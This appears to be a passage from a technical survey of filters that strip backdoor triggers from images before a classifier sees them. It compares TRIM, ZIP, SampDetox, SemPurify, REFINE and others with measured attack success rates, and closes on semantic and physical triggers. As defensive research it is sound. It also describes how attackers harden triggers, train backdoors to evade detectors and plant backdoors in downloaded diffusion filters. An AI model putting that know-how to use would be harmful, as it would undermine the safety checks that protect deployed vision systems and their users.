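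A changed answer does not prove that a region contains a trigger. Repainting a small object in an ordinary photograph would also change the answer if that object is what the model is meant to recognise, so TRIM can remove it by mistake. In a test on photographs with a physical patch, raising the limit on what TRIM could repaint from 0.15 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%.

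TRIM may also miss both triggers in an image if either is enough to activate the backdoor, because repainting one leaves the model's answer unchanged. In one test on images with two triggers, however, the attack success rate was only 3.5%. The rate was higher for input-specific patterns, at 16.3%.

With the standard 3-by-3-pixel patches, the average attack success rate was 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 5.1% on photographs. The blended triggers in this test were apparently just as small, so the results don't show that TRIM can remove a pattern covering the whole image. Its limit on region size makes it doubtful that it can.

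TRIM saves time by storing its results for image regions and reusing them when similar regions appear. After 1,000 photographs, it repainted only 28% of candidate regions. Reusing results can also spread mistakes. Loosening the rule for matching new regions to stored ones cut clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%, presumably because ordinary regions then matched stored triggers.

### Adding noise and restoring the image

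A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so a defender can use it to restore an image after deliberately adding enough noise to hide a trigger. If x₀ is the original image, its noisy version after t steps is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is random noise drawn from a standard bell curve for every pixel value. The number ᾱ_t starts near 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t grows. It is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_t), where each β is the small amount of noise added at one step.

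Pixel values in these models usually run from −1 to 1. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a typical size of 0.32. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, both numbers are 0.71. At ᾱ_t = 0.1, the image is multiplied by 0.32 and the noise has a typical size of 0.95, so little of the image is visible.

How well the noise hides a trigger depends on the trigger's total strength. Suppose that a triggered image differs from the clean one by d. The noisy versions of the two images then follow bell curves with the same spread and different centres, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

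ᾱ_t ‖d‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))

This is 4.5‖d‖² at ᾱ_t = 0.9, 0.5‖d‖² at 0.5 and about 0.06‖d‖² at 0.1. As it shrinks, the noisy images become harder to tell apart, and eventually no model could reliably detect the trigger. In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues prove more generally that every added step of noise brings whole collections of clean and triggered images closer together.

The same formula applies if d is the difference between a 30 and an 80 on a speed-limit sign, so noise hides content as fast as it hides a trigger of equal strength. The defender relies on the diffusion model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to restore the content but not the trigger. The noise must be strong enough to hide the trigger but weak enough that the model can still recover what the image showed.

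Shi and colleagues reduce the guesswork by keeping a blurred copy of the input. Their filter, ZIP, averages the pixels in each block and then runs a diffusion model that starts from pure noise. At each step, ZIP pulls the block averages of the picture being generated towards those of the blurred input, while the diffusion model supplies the detail within each block. For example, if a block contains the two values 6 and 2, ZIP keeps their average of 4, and the diffusion model has to supply the differences of +2 and −2.

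For CIFAR-10, ZIP also uses a greyscale copy in the same way. Compared with plain blurring, it raised average clean accuracy there from 52.0% to 77.2% and poisoned accuracy from 48.3% to 72.5%. Block size controls the trade-off, as the results for a blended pattern on Imagenette show.

| Block size in pixels | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 84.1% | 26.1% | 63.5% |
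| 4 by 4 | 81.4% | 8.4% | 78.4% |
| 8 by 8 | 71.0% | 7.7% | 67.1% |

Going from 4 to 8 hardly reduced attack success further, but it cost about ten points on both accuracy measures.

ZIP has a weakness that follows from its design. If A is the averaging step and A† copies each average back to every pixel in its block, the basic method returns

x₀ + A†Ap + δ

where p is the trigger and δ is an error that averages zero in each block. The term A†Ap is a blurred copy of the trigger. Shi and colleagues argue that it is usually negligible because triggers tend to be faint or finely detailed, and they let the diffusion model override the block averages towards the end of the process. A large solid patch is neither faint nor fine. When Miah and Bi tested ZIP on CIFAR-10 with a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, the attack success rate was 100%.

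*BDFirewall* attributes ZIP's failures to treating every kind of trigger the same way. SampDetox instead varies the amount of noise within an image. Yang and colleagues first measured how much noise it took to disable ten kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. Triggers that barely changed the image's appearance failed under weak noise. Those that survived weak noise were all fairly conspicuous, so a filter should be able to locate them.

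SampDetox first adds weak noise to the whole image and restores it, which should destroy faint triggers. It then compares the restored image with the original. Regions that changed a lot may contain a conspicuous trigger that the diffusion model could not reproduce, so SampDetox adds strong noise there and restores the image again. Most of the image never receives strong noise, so it keeps its detail.

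This works only if the diffusion model changes the trigger in the first round. If the model reproduces the patch accurately, the comparison shows no difference and the strong noise is not applied to it. Miah and Bi suspect that this happened with their 6-by-6-pixel patch, where the attack still succeeded 98.8% of the time after SampDetox.

Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023) built *DataElixir* to clean training sets, but it can also filter inputs. It repeats the noising and restoring several times, saves intermediate images from every round and has the model label them. For an ordinary photograph of a bird, most labels should be "bird". If the photograph contains a trigger, the early labels might be "aeroplane" and the later ones "bird". If the second most common label appears often enough, or if all the labels differ from the original one, DataElixir treats the image as suspicious and replaces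 it with one of the restored versions.

Unsuspicious images pass through unchanged. This preserves clean accuracy, but a trigger that DataElixir misses reaches the model intact.

Other networks can pull an image back towards familiar patterns. SifterNet, from 2025, uses a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. SifterNet too needs no access to the protected model.

### Restoring an image from a description of it

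A diffusion model that restores a blurred photograph may produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing. SemPurify, which Yu and colleagues posted in October 2026, reduces this risk by describing the image before blurring it.

An image-tagging network first describes the image with tags, which are words such as "church", "clock" and "cloudy", and with features, which are long lists of numbers that record finer visual detail. SemPurify then blurs the image. Finally, a text-to-image diffusion model builds a new picture from noise, taking the layout from the blurred image and the content from the tags and features. The defender can use ready-made networks for all of this.

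The tags are useful only if the trigger doesn't change them much. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a patch on an image of a church made the backdoored model answer "dog". It added the tags "daylight" and "lead to", but not "dog".

The features are a greater risk because the tagger computes them from the unblurred image, so they could carry traces of the trigger past the blur, much as skip connections do in an autoencoder. The results are consistent with this. For a blended cartoon trigger on Imagenette, SemPurify with tags alone reduced the attack success rate to 0.3%, but clean accuracy was only 56.8%. With features alone, attack success was 7.0% and clean accuracy was 73.4%. With both, they were 6.1% and 79.4%, so the features let more of the trigger through but preserved far more of the picture.

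### Six filters on the same backdoored models

Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with five other filters on three datasets: CIFAR-10, the German road signs of GTSRB, and Imagenette. For each dataset, they trained classifiers with five kinds of trigger, poisoning 5% of the training images each time:

- a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, or 9 by 9 on the larger Imagenette photographs;
- a hardened patch of the same size, which the attacker has trained to survive transformations;
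- blended noise over the whole image;
- a blended cartoon, which is also a pixel-level trigger despite its name, "Semantic Blended";
- an image warp.

The filters had no clean images from the task and no access to the model's internals. Each entry in the table gives clean accuracy / attack success rate / poisoned accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the five triggers.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
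|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 / 99.9 / 10.1 | 98.1 / 99.8 / 5.9 | 86.2 / 89.9 / 18.8 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3 / 21.9 / 43.5 | 51.4 / 8.5 / 44.7 | 77.8 / 20.3 / 58.5 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 / 40.3 / 45.9 | 97.3 / 26.2 / 65.7 | 80.7 / 35.7 / 44.8 |
| ZIP | 75.7 / 2.7 / 71.7 | 81.3 / 6.8 / 75.3 | 81.3 / 6.6 / 78.8 |
| DataElixir | 88.6 / 1.3 / 68.9 | 94.8 / 13.6 / 34.3 | 86.3 / 34.4 / 55.7 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 / 0.9 / 74.5 | 51.9 / 5.3 / 47.0 | 85.7 / 29.4 / 59.1 |
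| SemPurify | 86.3 / 1.2 / 85.0 | 90.8 / 2.4 / 85.8 | 83.7 / 3.2 / 82.6 |

Without a filter, poisoned accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 10% because one image in ten belongs to the attacker's target class. The attack success rates evidently exclude these images, since some of the rates are far below 10%.

SemPurify, SampDetox and DataElixir have almost equal attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with SampDetox's slightly lower. But the model classifies 85.0% of triggered images correctly with SemPurify, compared with 74.5% with SampDetox and 68.9% with DataElixir. On Imagenette photographs with the blended cartoon, BDMAE left an attack success rate of just 0.7%, yet the model classified only 42.7% of the triggered images correctly.

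ShrinkPad did not stop the hardened patch. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 2.9% for the ordinary patch and 91.1% for the hardened one. Clean accuracy was also higher with the hardened patch (91.5% versus 58.0%), probably because that model was trained on transformed images.

Two experiments gave conflicting results for the hardened patch on road signs. Shi and colleagues found that ShrinkPad left an attack success rate of 100%, while Yu and colleagues measured 3.0%. Clean accuracy after shrinking was 97.4% in Shi's experiment but 43.9% in Yu's. Yu's model apparently had not learned to handle shrunken images, so its patch may not actually have been hardened.

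Against blended noise, the filters ranked differently on small and large images. On CIFAR-10, DataElixir and SampDetox both reduced attack success rates to below 1%. On Imagenette, the success rate was 96.7% after DataElixir and 97.7% after SampDetox, compared with 4.6% after ZIP and 0.3% after SemPurify. Yu and colleagues explain that DataElixir lets undetected triggers through, and they show a photograph on which the noise was still visible after SampDetox.

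Image size may also matter. An Imagenette photograph has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, so a noise trigger of the same strength per pixel has a ‖d‖² 64 times as large. By the formula above, if a filter hides the trigger in the small picture at ᾱ_t = 0.9, it must add much more noise, lowering ᾱ_t to about 0.12, to hide it equally well in the photograph.

BDMAE did badly on average because three of the five triggers cover the whole image. It was excellent against patches on road signs, where its poisoned accuracy for the ordinary patch was 97.7%, compared with 92.8% for SemPurify. A defender who is confident that the trigger is a small patch has good reason to prefer BDMAE for road signs.

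Measures of image quality can favour a filter that leaves the trigger in place. Structural similarity, for example, compares the filter's output with its input, so a filter that did nothing would get the maximum score of 1. BDMAE's output was usually the closest to its input. It scored 0.99 on warped images, but on CIFAR-10 the warp still activated the backdoor 57% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also tested two other kinds of model. One was CLIP, which matches images with text, with a backdoor triggered by nearly invisible changes. On photographs of pets, SemPurify cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 3.2%, while ShrinkPad left it at 47.9%. The other was a super-resolution network with a backdoor that makes it output the attacker's picture. SemPurify reduced the output's similarity to that picture from 0.86 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical. It also made the network worse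 at ordinary use, reducing the similarity between clean outputs and the correct images from 0.89 to 0.78.

These results come from the team that built SemPurify, and some of their choices put rival filters at a disadvantage. They used DataElixir only on test images, although it was designed to clean training data. They also ruled out using clean images from the task, which a diffusion model may need to restore unusual pictures such as road signs. SampDetox had a clean accuracy of 51.9% on GTSRB in their test, but 87.5% when Miah and Bi gave it a diffusion model trained on that dataset.

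Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. SemPurify's poisoned accuracy on warped Imagenette photographs is 82.3% in the main comparison, but 76.9% in the experiment on tags and features, for what appears to be the same set-up.

Patch size is a bigger gap in the evidence. In SemPurify's test on CIFAR-10, attacks using the ordinary 2 by 2 patch succeeded about 1% of the time against both ZIP and SampDetox. The 6 by 6 patch that defeated both filters has nine times the area. In *Beyond Small Patches*, the attack success rate against ZIP on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.6% with 3 by 3 pixel patches to 39.1% with 7 by 7 patches. SemPurify also begins with a blur, so a defender should test it on larger patches before relying on it.

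*Beyond Small Patches* and Miah and Bi also compare their own filters with rivals. Lite-BD had the best averages on CIFAR-10, with 7.2% of attacks succeeding and 82.1% of triggered images classified correctly. On road signs, SampDetox classified 78.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 68.0% for Lite-BD, which still let 54.4% of patch attacks succeed.

### Time per image and the final choice

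Yu and colleagues timed the filters on 256-by-256-pixel photographs, using one data-centre graphics processor. ShrinkPad took 0.005 seconds per image, BDMAE 0.21, SemPurify 0.51, ZIP 1.04, SampDetox 12.2 and DataElixir 15.3. One image at a time, that processor could filter about 170,000 images a day with SemPurify but fewer than 6,000 with DataElixir. SemPurify used the most memory, 5.8 gigabytes compared with 0.1 for ShrinkPad.

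A service can reduce the computation per image by processing images together. Shi and colleagues tile small images into a large one, so that a diffusion model built for 256 by 256 pixels can restore 64 CIFAR-10 pictures at once. They also suggest running a fast detector first and filtering only suspicious images, but any trigger the detector misses then reaches the model.

TRIM's speed depends on its components. With a large diffusion model for repainting, it took about 7 seconds per photograph. A simple method that fills each hole from the surrounding pixels did all the repainting in a CIFAR-10 picture in about 4 milliseconds, not counting segmentation.

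The table below assumes that the defender can obtain trustworthy ready-made networks for the filters that need them. "Labels" means that the filter must query the protected model during filtering.

| Filter | Data needed | Access needed | Triggers handled | Cost per photograph | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | None | None | Small patches, some faint patterns | 0.005 s | Hardened patches; lost detail in small images |
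| Februus | Clean images to train the generator | Weights | Patches | One heat map and one repainting | Cuts out real content |
| BDMAE | None | Labels | Patches | 0.2 s | Patterns over the whole image |
| TRIM | None | Labels | Patches, including several at once | About 7 s | Removes small objects; input-specific patterns |
| ZIP | None, but a diffusion model suited to the images | None | Small patches, blends, warps | 1 s | Large patches |
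| DataElixir | As for ZIP | Labels | Most kinds in small images | 15 s | Undetected triggers pass unchanged |
| SampDetox | As for ZIP | None | Most kinds in small images | 12 s | Large patches; blended noise in photographs |
| SemPurify | None | None | Small patches, blends, warps | 0.5 s and 5.8 GB of memory | Some loss of detail; large patches untested |

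## Checking the assumptions against pixel-level triggers

The filters described so far work differently but all rest on the same five assumptions. By checking each assumption separately, a defender can learn why a filter fails and what to change, which they can't learn from the attack success rate alone. The checks use test triggers and sometimes a model the tester has deliberately backdoored.

| Assumption | Check | Sign of failure |
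|---|---|---|
| 1. The trigger is more fragile than the content | Increase the filter's strength in steps, measuring attack success and clean accuracy each time | Clean accuracy collapses while many attacks still succeed |
| 2. The filter cannot reproduce the trigger | Filter the same images with and without a test trigger, and compare the outputs | The outputs differ almost as much as the inputs did |
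| 3. The model still works on filtered images | Measure clean accuracy for each class, using the model that the filter will protect | A large drop, overall or in a few classes |
| 4. The attacker did not prepare the backdoor for the filter | Test a backdoored model that has trained on filtered images | Attack success far above that of an ordinary backdoor |
| 5. The filter is honest | Run a second filter from an unrelated source on the same images | The model often gives different answers after the two filters |

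### The trigger is more fragile than the content

A backdoored model can learn to tolerate changes to its trigger. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained models on dynamic triggers, small patches whose pattern and position vary from one image to the next. Moving or resizing such a patch produces something close to what the model saw in training.

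On CIFAR-10, these backdoors worked almost every time without a filter. Mirroring the images left an attack success rate of 93.4% for patches with random patterns and 88.6% for patches made by a generator network. Adding a border and cropping at a random position left rates of 89.2% and 73.2%. Shrinking the images to half size and enlarging them again, the operation that did best in Miah and Bi's comparison, reduced the rates to 57.4% and 66.5% but lowered clean accuracy by more than 15 points. Februus, which repaints the most influential region, cut the success rate of a fixed patch to 0.25% but left it at 72% to 82% for dynamic patches.

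Those results date from 2020, and newer filters such as TRIM have done better against patterns that change with each image.

Testing a filter at one strength can't show whether another setting works better. Chen and colleagues, who designed REFINE, tested a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 while varying ShrinkPad's border width and the share of the image that BDMAE hides. Stronger filtering lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. But Sun and colleagues found that a stronger ShrinkPad setting let more attacks through on the same dataset, so testers should measure several settings instead of assuming that stronger filtering always blocks more attacks.

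A trigger's visibility does not reliably indicate how easily noise removes it. SampDetox relies on a link between the two, adding strong noise only where the image changed noticeably in the first round. *BDFirewall* gives the counterexample of a patch of a few pixels, which hardly affects the overall similarity between the clean and triggered images but takes strong noise to remove because it completely replaces the pixels it covers.

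*BDFirewall* therefore removes different kinds of trigger in three stages:

- A first network locates patches that don't fit their surroundings, and a second one repaints them.
- Another network estimates any pattern laid over the whole image, which the filter then subtracts. On a clean image, the estimate should be zero.
- A diffusion model adds a little noise and removes it in 20 steps, to destroy faint triggers.

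The order matters because noise added at the start would blur the sharp differences that give a patch away.

This filter has been tested fairly broadly, against 11 attacks on three image datasets. The size of its advantage over ZIP and SampDetox is less certain, because the average improvement in attack success rate is given as 33 points in the paper's summary but as 50 to 73 points, depending on the dataset, in its results section. The filter's networks are trained on artificial patches and overlays that the defender adds to clean images, so the filter may miss a trigger unlike any of these.

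### The filter cannot reproduce the trigger

A tester can measure how much of a trigger gets through without using a backdoored model at all. With g as the filter and T(x) as the triggered image, as before, the remaining share is

r = ‖g(T(x)) − g(x)‖ / ‖T(x) − x‖

A value of 0 means the filter has removed the trigger, and a value of 1 means the trigger has passed through at full strength. In the earlier four-pixel example, r is 0.71 for the bright corner and 1 for the contrast between sky and ground. If the filter adds random noise, the tester should use the same noise for both images, since otherwise the outputs would differ even without a trigger.

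This measure helps explain why a filter failed, but it can't replace the attack success rate. A backdoor may respond even if the filter leaves only a faint trace of the trigger, and r can be high even if the trigger is gone, because the filter has repainted the area badly.

This assumption is harder to satisfy for photographs than for simple drawings. Salem and colleagues trained an autoencoder on clean images and used it against their generated dynamic triggers. On handwritten digits, it stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 4.8% on clean images and 25% on triggered ones.

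In the second of those figures, "accuracy" means the attack success rate, because Salem and colleagues count the attacker's label as the correct answer for triggered images. That rate started near 100%, so about 75% of the attacks still worked. They attribute this to the amount of detail in photographs. An autoencoder for digits only has to reproduce pale strokes on a dark background, but one for photographs must be able to reproduce small blotches of many colours, and that probably lets it reproduce many patches too.

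A trigger can also consist entirely of ordinary picture content. One attack in the REFINE experiments uses rotation as the trigger. A rotated photograph contains no foreign pattern, so a network that restores photographs is unlikely to straighten it. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% after ShrinkPad, 100% after BDMAE and 98.9% after ZIP. The rates were almost the same on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. A defender could add a random rotation to the filter, but that would address only one of many possible distortions.

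A defender can respond by narrowing the autoencoder or training it against artificial triggers, as Do and colleagues did with some success on several pixel-level attacks. A defender with the model's weights can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the model and then train a filter to remove it. Chen and colleagues tested three such methods. The most recent, BTI-DBF, worked well against a patch, leaving attack success rates of 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.2% on ImageNet. Against a blended pattern, the rates were 61.5% and 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed pattern looked quite different from the real one, so the filter had been trained to remove the wrong pattern.

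### The model still works on filtered images

A filtered image may look fine to a person and still cause the model to make errors. Further results from *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* show that how many errors it makes depends on the model as well as the filter. The study considers a dishonest company that offers dataset distillation as a service, such as compressing 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures into 100 artificial ones, and hides a backdoor in the result.

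The researchers put a denoising autoencoder in front of 16 backdoored classifiers, covering four image datasets, two network designs and two distillation methods. It stopped most of the attacks, but one still succeeded every time and another succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the autoencoder removed useful information along with the trigger.

The damage to clean accuracy varied widely. Classifiers trained with the older distillation method lost between 9 and 37 points, while those trained with the newer one lost between 2 and 16. One classifier for photographed house numbers fell from 37.5% to 7.3%, worse than guessing at random among the ten digits. Distilled datasets are an unusual case, but the spread shows why a filter's clean accuracy with one model is a poor predictor of its clean accuracy with another.

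More recent results show the same dependence. ShrinkPad lowered the clean accuracy of Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers by 24 points on average. It lowered the clean accuracy of CLIP, which matches images with text, by only 0.3 points on photographs of everyday objects and 2.6 on photographs of pets. CLIP was trained on a far wider range of pictures, which may make it more tolerant of the filter, although the photographs' larger size probably helped too.

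Some tasks also tolerate less damage to the image. A classifier can give the right label if the main subject survives, whereas an object detector has to find every object in the picture. *ODPure* criticises filters that apply one fixed strength of noise or blur, because they disrupt the trigger but reconstruct the image less carefully. It instead corrupts each image in several ways and combines the detector's predictions.

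If a filter lowers clean accuracy, the first thing to try is one trained on images from the task. Such training probably explains why SampDetox did so much better on road signs in Miah and Bi's test. If the defender can obtain the model's output probabilities and gradients, they can also use these to train the filter, as Do and colleagues did. Both approaches have improved results on standard datasets, but neither helps if the model needs the same details that activate the backdoor.

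### Changing the labels along with the images

Chen and colleagues support their argument that filters trade accuracy for protection with a theorem about how far filtering can change the model's answers. Let F(x) be the list of probabilities that the model assigns to its K labels for an image x, and let x̃ be the filtered image. Then, on average over the images,

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

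where μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the model's internal features before and after filtering. The Wasserstein distance W₁ measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. The number α is at least 1 and is larger the more closely each filtered image is tied to one particular original.

If filtering hardly moves the features, the right-hand side is small and the model's outputs hardly change, so a triggered image still gets the attacker's label. Chen and colleagues argue that filters built to preserve clean accuracy have this problem.

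The theorem is weaker than the argument built on it. It applies to one collection of images at a time, so it doesn't rule out a filter that changes triggered images a lot and leaves clean ones alone. BDMAE did this with small patches on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, reducing attack success to 0.7% while lowering clean accuracy by 1.4 points. The bound is also loose. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than √2 apart, so with ten labels the theorem adds information only if W₁ is below about 0.22. The trade-off is therefore a real problem when a filter cannot distinguish the trigger from the content, but it doesn't hold for all triggers.

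REFINE's remedy is a table that reassigns the model's output labels. During training, the autoencoder learns to alter images so that the model's predictions on them, once translated through the table, match its predictions on the unfiltered images. A second term in the training objective pulls filtered images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

The table forces the autoencoder to rebuild each image by ensuring that an unchanged image always gets the wrong label. Without the table, the autoencoder could satisfy the training objective by returning every image unchanged, trigger included.

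Across seven attacks and two datasets, REFINE reduced attack success rates from 81–100% to at most 2.7%. For the rotation trigger that defeated the other three filters, the rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.2%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Chen and colleagues write that clean accuracy improved on ImageNet, but in their figures it rose for only three attacks, by less than one point each, and fell for the other four, by as much as 4.5 points.

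When they removed only the label table, clean accuracy barely changed, but six of the seven attacks succeeded between 63% and 99.5% of the time. They take this to confirm the trade-off. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. Their autoencoder is a U-Net, which has skip connections, and Do and colleagues had already found that a filter with skip connections lets nearly every trigger through. A fairer comparison would use a narrow autoencoder without skip connections.

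The main results also omit poisoned accuracy. Anyone considering REFINE should measure it first, because the label table can hide a backdoor that still activates.

### The attacker did not prepare the backdoor for the filter

Most published tests use attacks designed without knowledge of the filter. But many filters are public, and an attacker who controls training can apply them during training, as with the hardened patch that still works after ShrinkPad.

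Such preparation can also help against filters that the attacker did not have in mind. On the larger Imagenette photographs, Yu and colleagues measured these attack success rates for the ordinary patch and the hardened one:

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Hardened patch |
|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 1.6% | 20.5% |
| ZIP | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| DataElixir | 0.9% | 46.2% |
| SampDetox | 1.0% | 31.1% |
| SemPurify | 1.0% | 7.3% |

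The attacker had trained this patch only to survive simple changes such as resizing. On CIFAR-10's small images, BDMAE was the only one of the five with a clear increase. No attacker in the main experiments prepared specifically for SemPurify, so its low rates apply to attackers who don't know about it.

An attacker can sometimes train a backdoor to evade a defence with little loss of accuracy or attack success. Salem and colleagues tested one of their dynamic backdoors against a detector made up of 50 classifiers that judge whether a model contains a backdoor, and 98% of them recognised it. After they trained the model against a similar detector of their own, only one of the 50 did, and both clean accuracy and attack success fell by less than 1%. They tested a detector, not a filter, but an attacker could apply the same method to any filter they can run themselves.

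An attacker can also have several triggers that work on the same model. In the dataset distillation study, the trigger changed throughout distillation, and the final model responded to the earlier versions too. A filter trained to remove one recovered trigger might therefore let another through.

A trigger may even survive a filter that the attacker didn't take into account when designing it. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied attacks on training sets enlarged with computer-generated pictures. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, so checking the labels doesn't expose them. The trigger here is a slight change that arises inside a diffusion model while it creates the picture. Twenty people tried to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five and were wrong 80.2% of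 the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

DataElixir reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 78.3% on a small version of CIFAR-10, from 72.4% to 51.2% on ten ImageNet classes and from 97.6% to 81.5% on photographs of faces. Xiang and colleagues describe this step only as "data purifying", but they list DataElixir among the defences for training data, so they most likely cleaned the training images, not the inputs to a finished model. If so, the figures don't measure how often a filtered input still activates a backdoor.

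They are still a warning for anyone who filters inputs with a diffusion model, because DataElixir adds noise and restores the image in much the same way in both uses. A trigger generated by one diffusion model may resemble the natural images that another produces. If so, the second assumption would fail here, and an attacker who had also prepared for DataElixir might do even better.

The usual reply is to make the filter unpredictable, but randomness alone is not enough. ShrinkPad already places each image at a random position, and the hardened patch survives because the model was trained on many such positions. The defender's secret has to be something the attacker can't cover by training on many examples.

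REFINE comes closer to this. With ten labels, there are 1,334,961 tables that give every label a new meaning, and each defender trains a separate autoencoder. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method and trained the backdoored model together with a simulated filter and a random table. REFINE still kept the attack success rate at about 1% on both datasets. The joint training also made the attacker's model less attractive by cutting its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 91.7% to 84.5% before any filtering.

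That test could have been harder. The simulated attacker trained the model to work well with REFINE on ordinary images, in the hope that the defender's autoencoder would then have little left to learn. A more direct attacker would train the model so that triggered images still produce the intended label after filtering through many different autoencoders and tables. Until someone tests REFINE against such an attack, its resistance to prepared attackers is promising but not established.

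### The filter is honest

A learned filter is also a neural network, so it can have a backdoor too. Training a diffusion model from scratch takes a lot of computing time (one standard model took more than two weeks on eight graphics processors), so most defenders download a pretrained one. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens if that model has a backdoor.

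In the experiments, the classifier had no backdoor. The diffusion model was meant to protect it from adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to make even a classifier without a backdoor misclassify them. With a diffusion model that had no backdoor, the classifier got 11.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images wrong, close to its ordinary error rate. With a backdoored diffusion model, it got 81.7% wrong. The corresponding figures were 41.6% and 94.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 37.2% and 70.5% on photographs of faces.

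Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoored filter. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 89.0% with this filter and 89.2% with one without a backdoor, and protection against adversarial inputs without the trigger fell by only about two points. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of noise over a fivefold range of steps, but the attack success rate stayed around 78%.

The backdoor also weakened a type of defense that uses a diffusion model to certify mathematically that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's output. For one such size on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images that were certified and correctly classified fell from 59.8% to 8.7%, while the share for clean images fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

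None of these experiments included a backdoored filter in front of a backdoored classifier, the case that matters most for input purification. The attack would presumably be easier there, because the filter would only need to leave the classifier's trigger in place.

Training the filter oneself removes the risk of a dishonest supplier but not of poisoned data. Li and colleagues took a clean diffusion model and continued its training on CIFAR-10 images, some of which carried the trigger. The attack success rate was 41.5% with 0.3% of the images poisoned and 74.9% with 1% poisoned. A defender who trains the filter therefore also needs images they can vouch for.

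Li and colleagues also propose a test for downloaded diffusion models. The tester adds noise to clean images until almost nothing of them remains, restores them with the diffusion model, and checks which labels the classifier assigns. A model without a backdoor should produce images with a mixture of labels. A backdoored one may drift towards images containing its trigger, which the classifier then tends to give the same label. In a trial with ten models of each kind, the difference was clear when the attacker wanted one particular label, but the results overlapped when the attacker wanted only to cause errors.

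Other researchers try to reconstruct the trigger from the diffusion model. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this more accurately than two earlier methods, Elijah and TERD. But its tests use models that generate the attacker's chosen picture when the trigger appears in their starting noise. Li and colleagues argue that Elijah would miss a backdoor in a filter, because the trigger is in the input image and there is no single picture to look for. The newer method may miss such backdoors too.

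A defender can avoid having to find the trigger by comparing the model's answers after two filters from unrelated sources. A trigger made for one filter should have little effect on the other, so the answers should diverge on triggered images, as the gap between 11.6% and 81.7% suggests. Li and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It roughly doubles the computation, and it fails if both filters derive from the same tampered model. A defender who can trust no downloaded network can still use fixed operations such as shrinking and blurring, which have no learned weights that could hide a backdoor.

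## Why a semantic trigger can pass through a filter

A filter relies on some difference between the trigger and the rest of the image. For example, the trigger may be more fragile than the content, or unlike anything in ordinary pictures. A semantic trigger may not differ in any such way because it is part of what the picture shows, so a filter that keeps the content also keeps the trigger.

### What counts as a semantic trigger

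In an early definition, Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a backdoor semantic if it makes the model produce the attacker's output on unmodified digital inputs. They tried cars with racing stripes, green cars, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. CIFAR-10 already contained 21 photographs of the first kind, 30 of the second and 12 of the third, so nobody had to edit an image to add a trigger. The team held back three photographs of each kind and randomly rotated and cropped them to make 1,000 test images. Immediately after the attack, the model labelled almost all of these as birds.

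The attacker can choose a feature that occurs without their help, such as a car's colour, or one that only they can supply, such as an unusual hat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also describe a backdoor that makes cars classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Any billboard with that advertisement would activate the backdoor without the attacker touching the billboard or the camera.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues later tested physical objects as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. They used the 3,205 photographs to build face-recognition models that identify anyone wearing the chosen object as one particular person. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, six of the seven objects caused this misidentification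 at least 98% of the time in one network design, and the earrings did so 69% of the time.

Public image collections already contain suitable photographs. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear next to many other objects. Jeans, for instance, appear in pictures of motorcycles, guitars and skateboards. Someone who relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger without taking or editing any pictures.

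A trigger can also combine things that are harmless separately. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a face-recognition model that identifies two people correctly when each appears alone, but reports a third person when they appear together. Another model detects a traffic light when the image shows a person holding an umbrella overhead. Across seven tasks, the attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time on average and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.5%.

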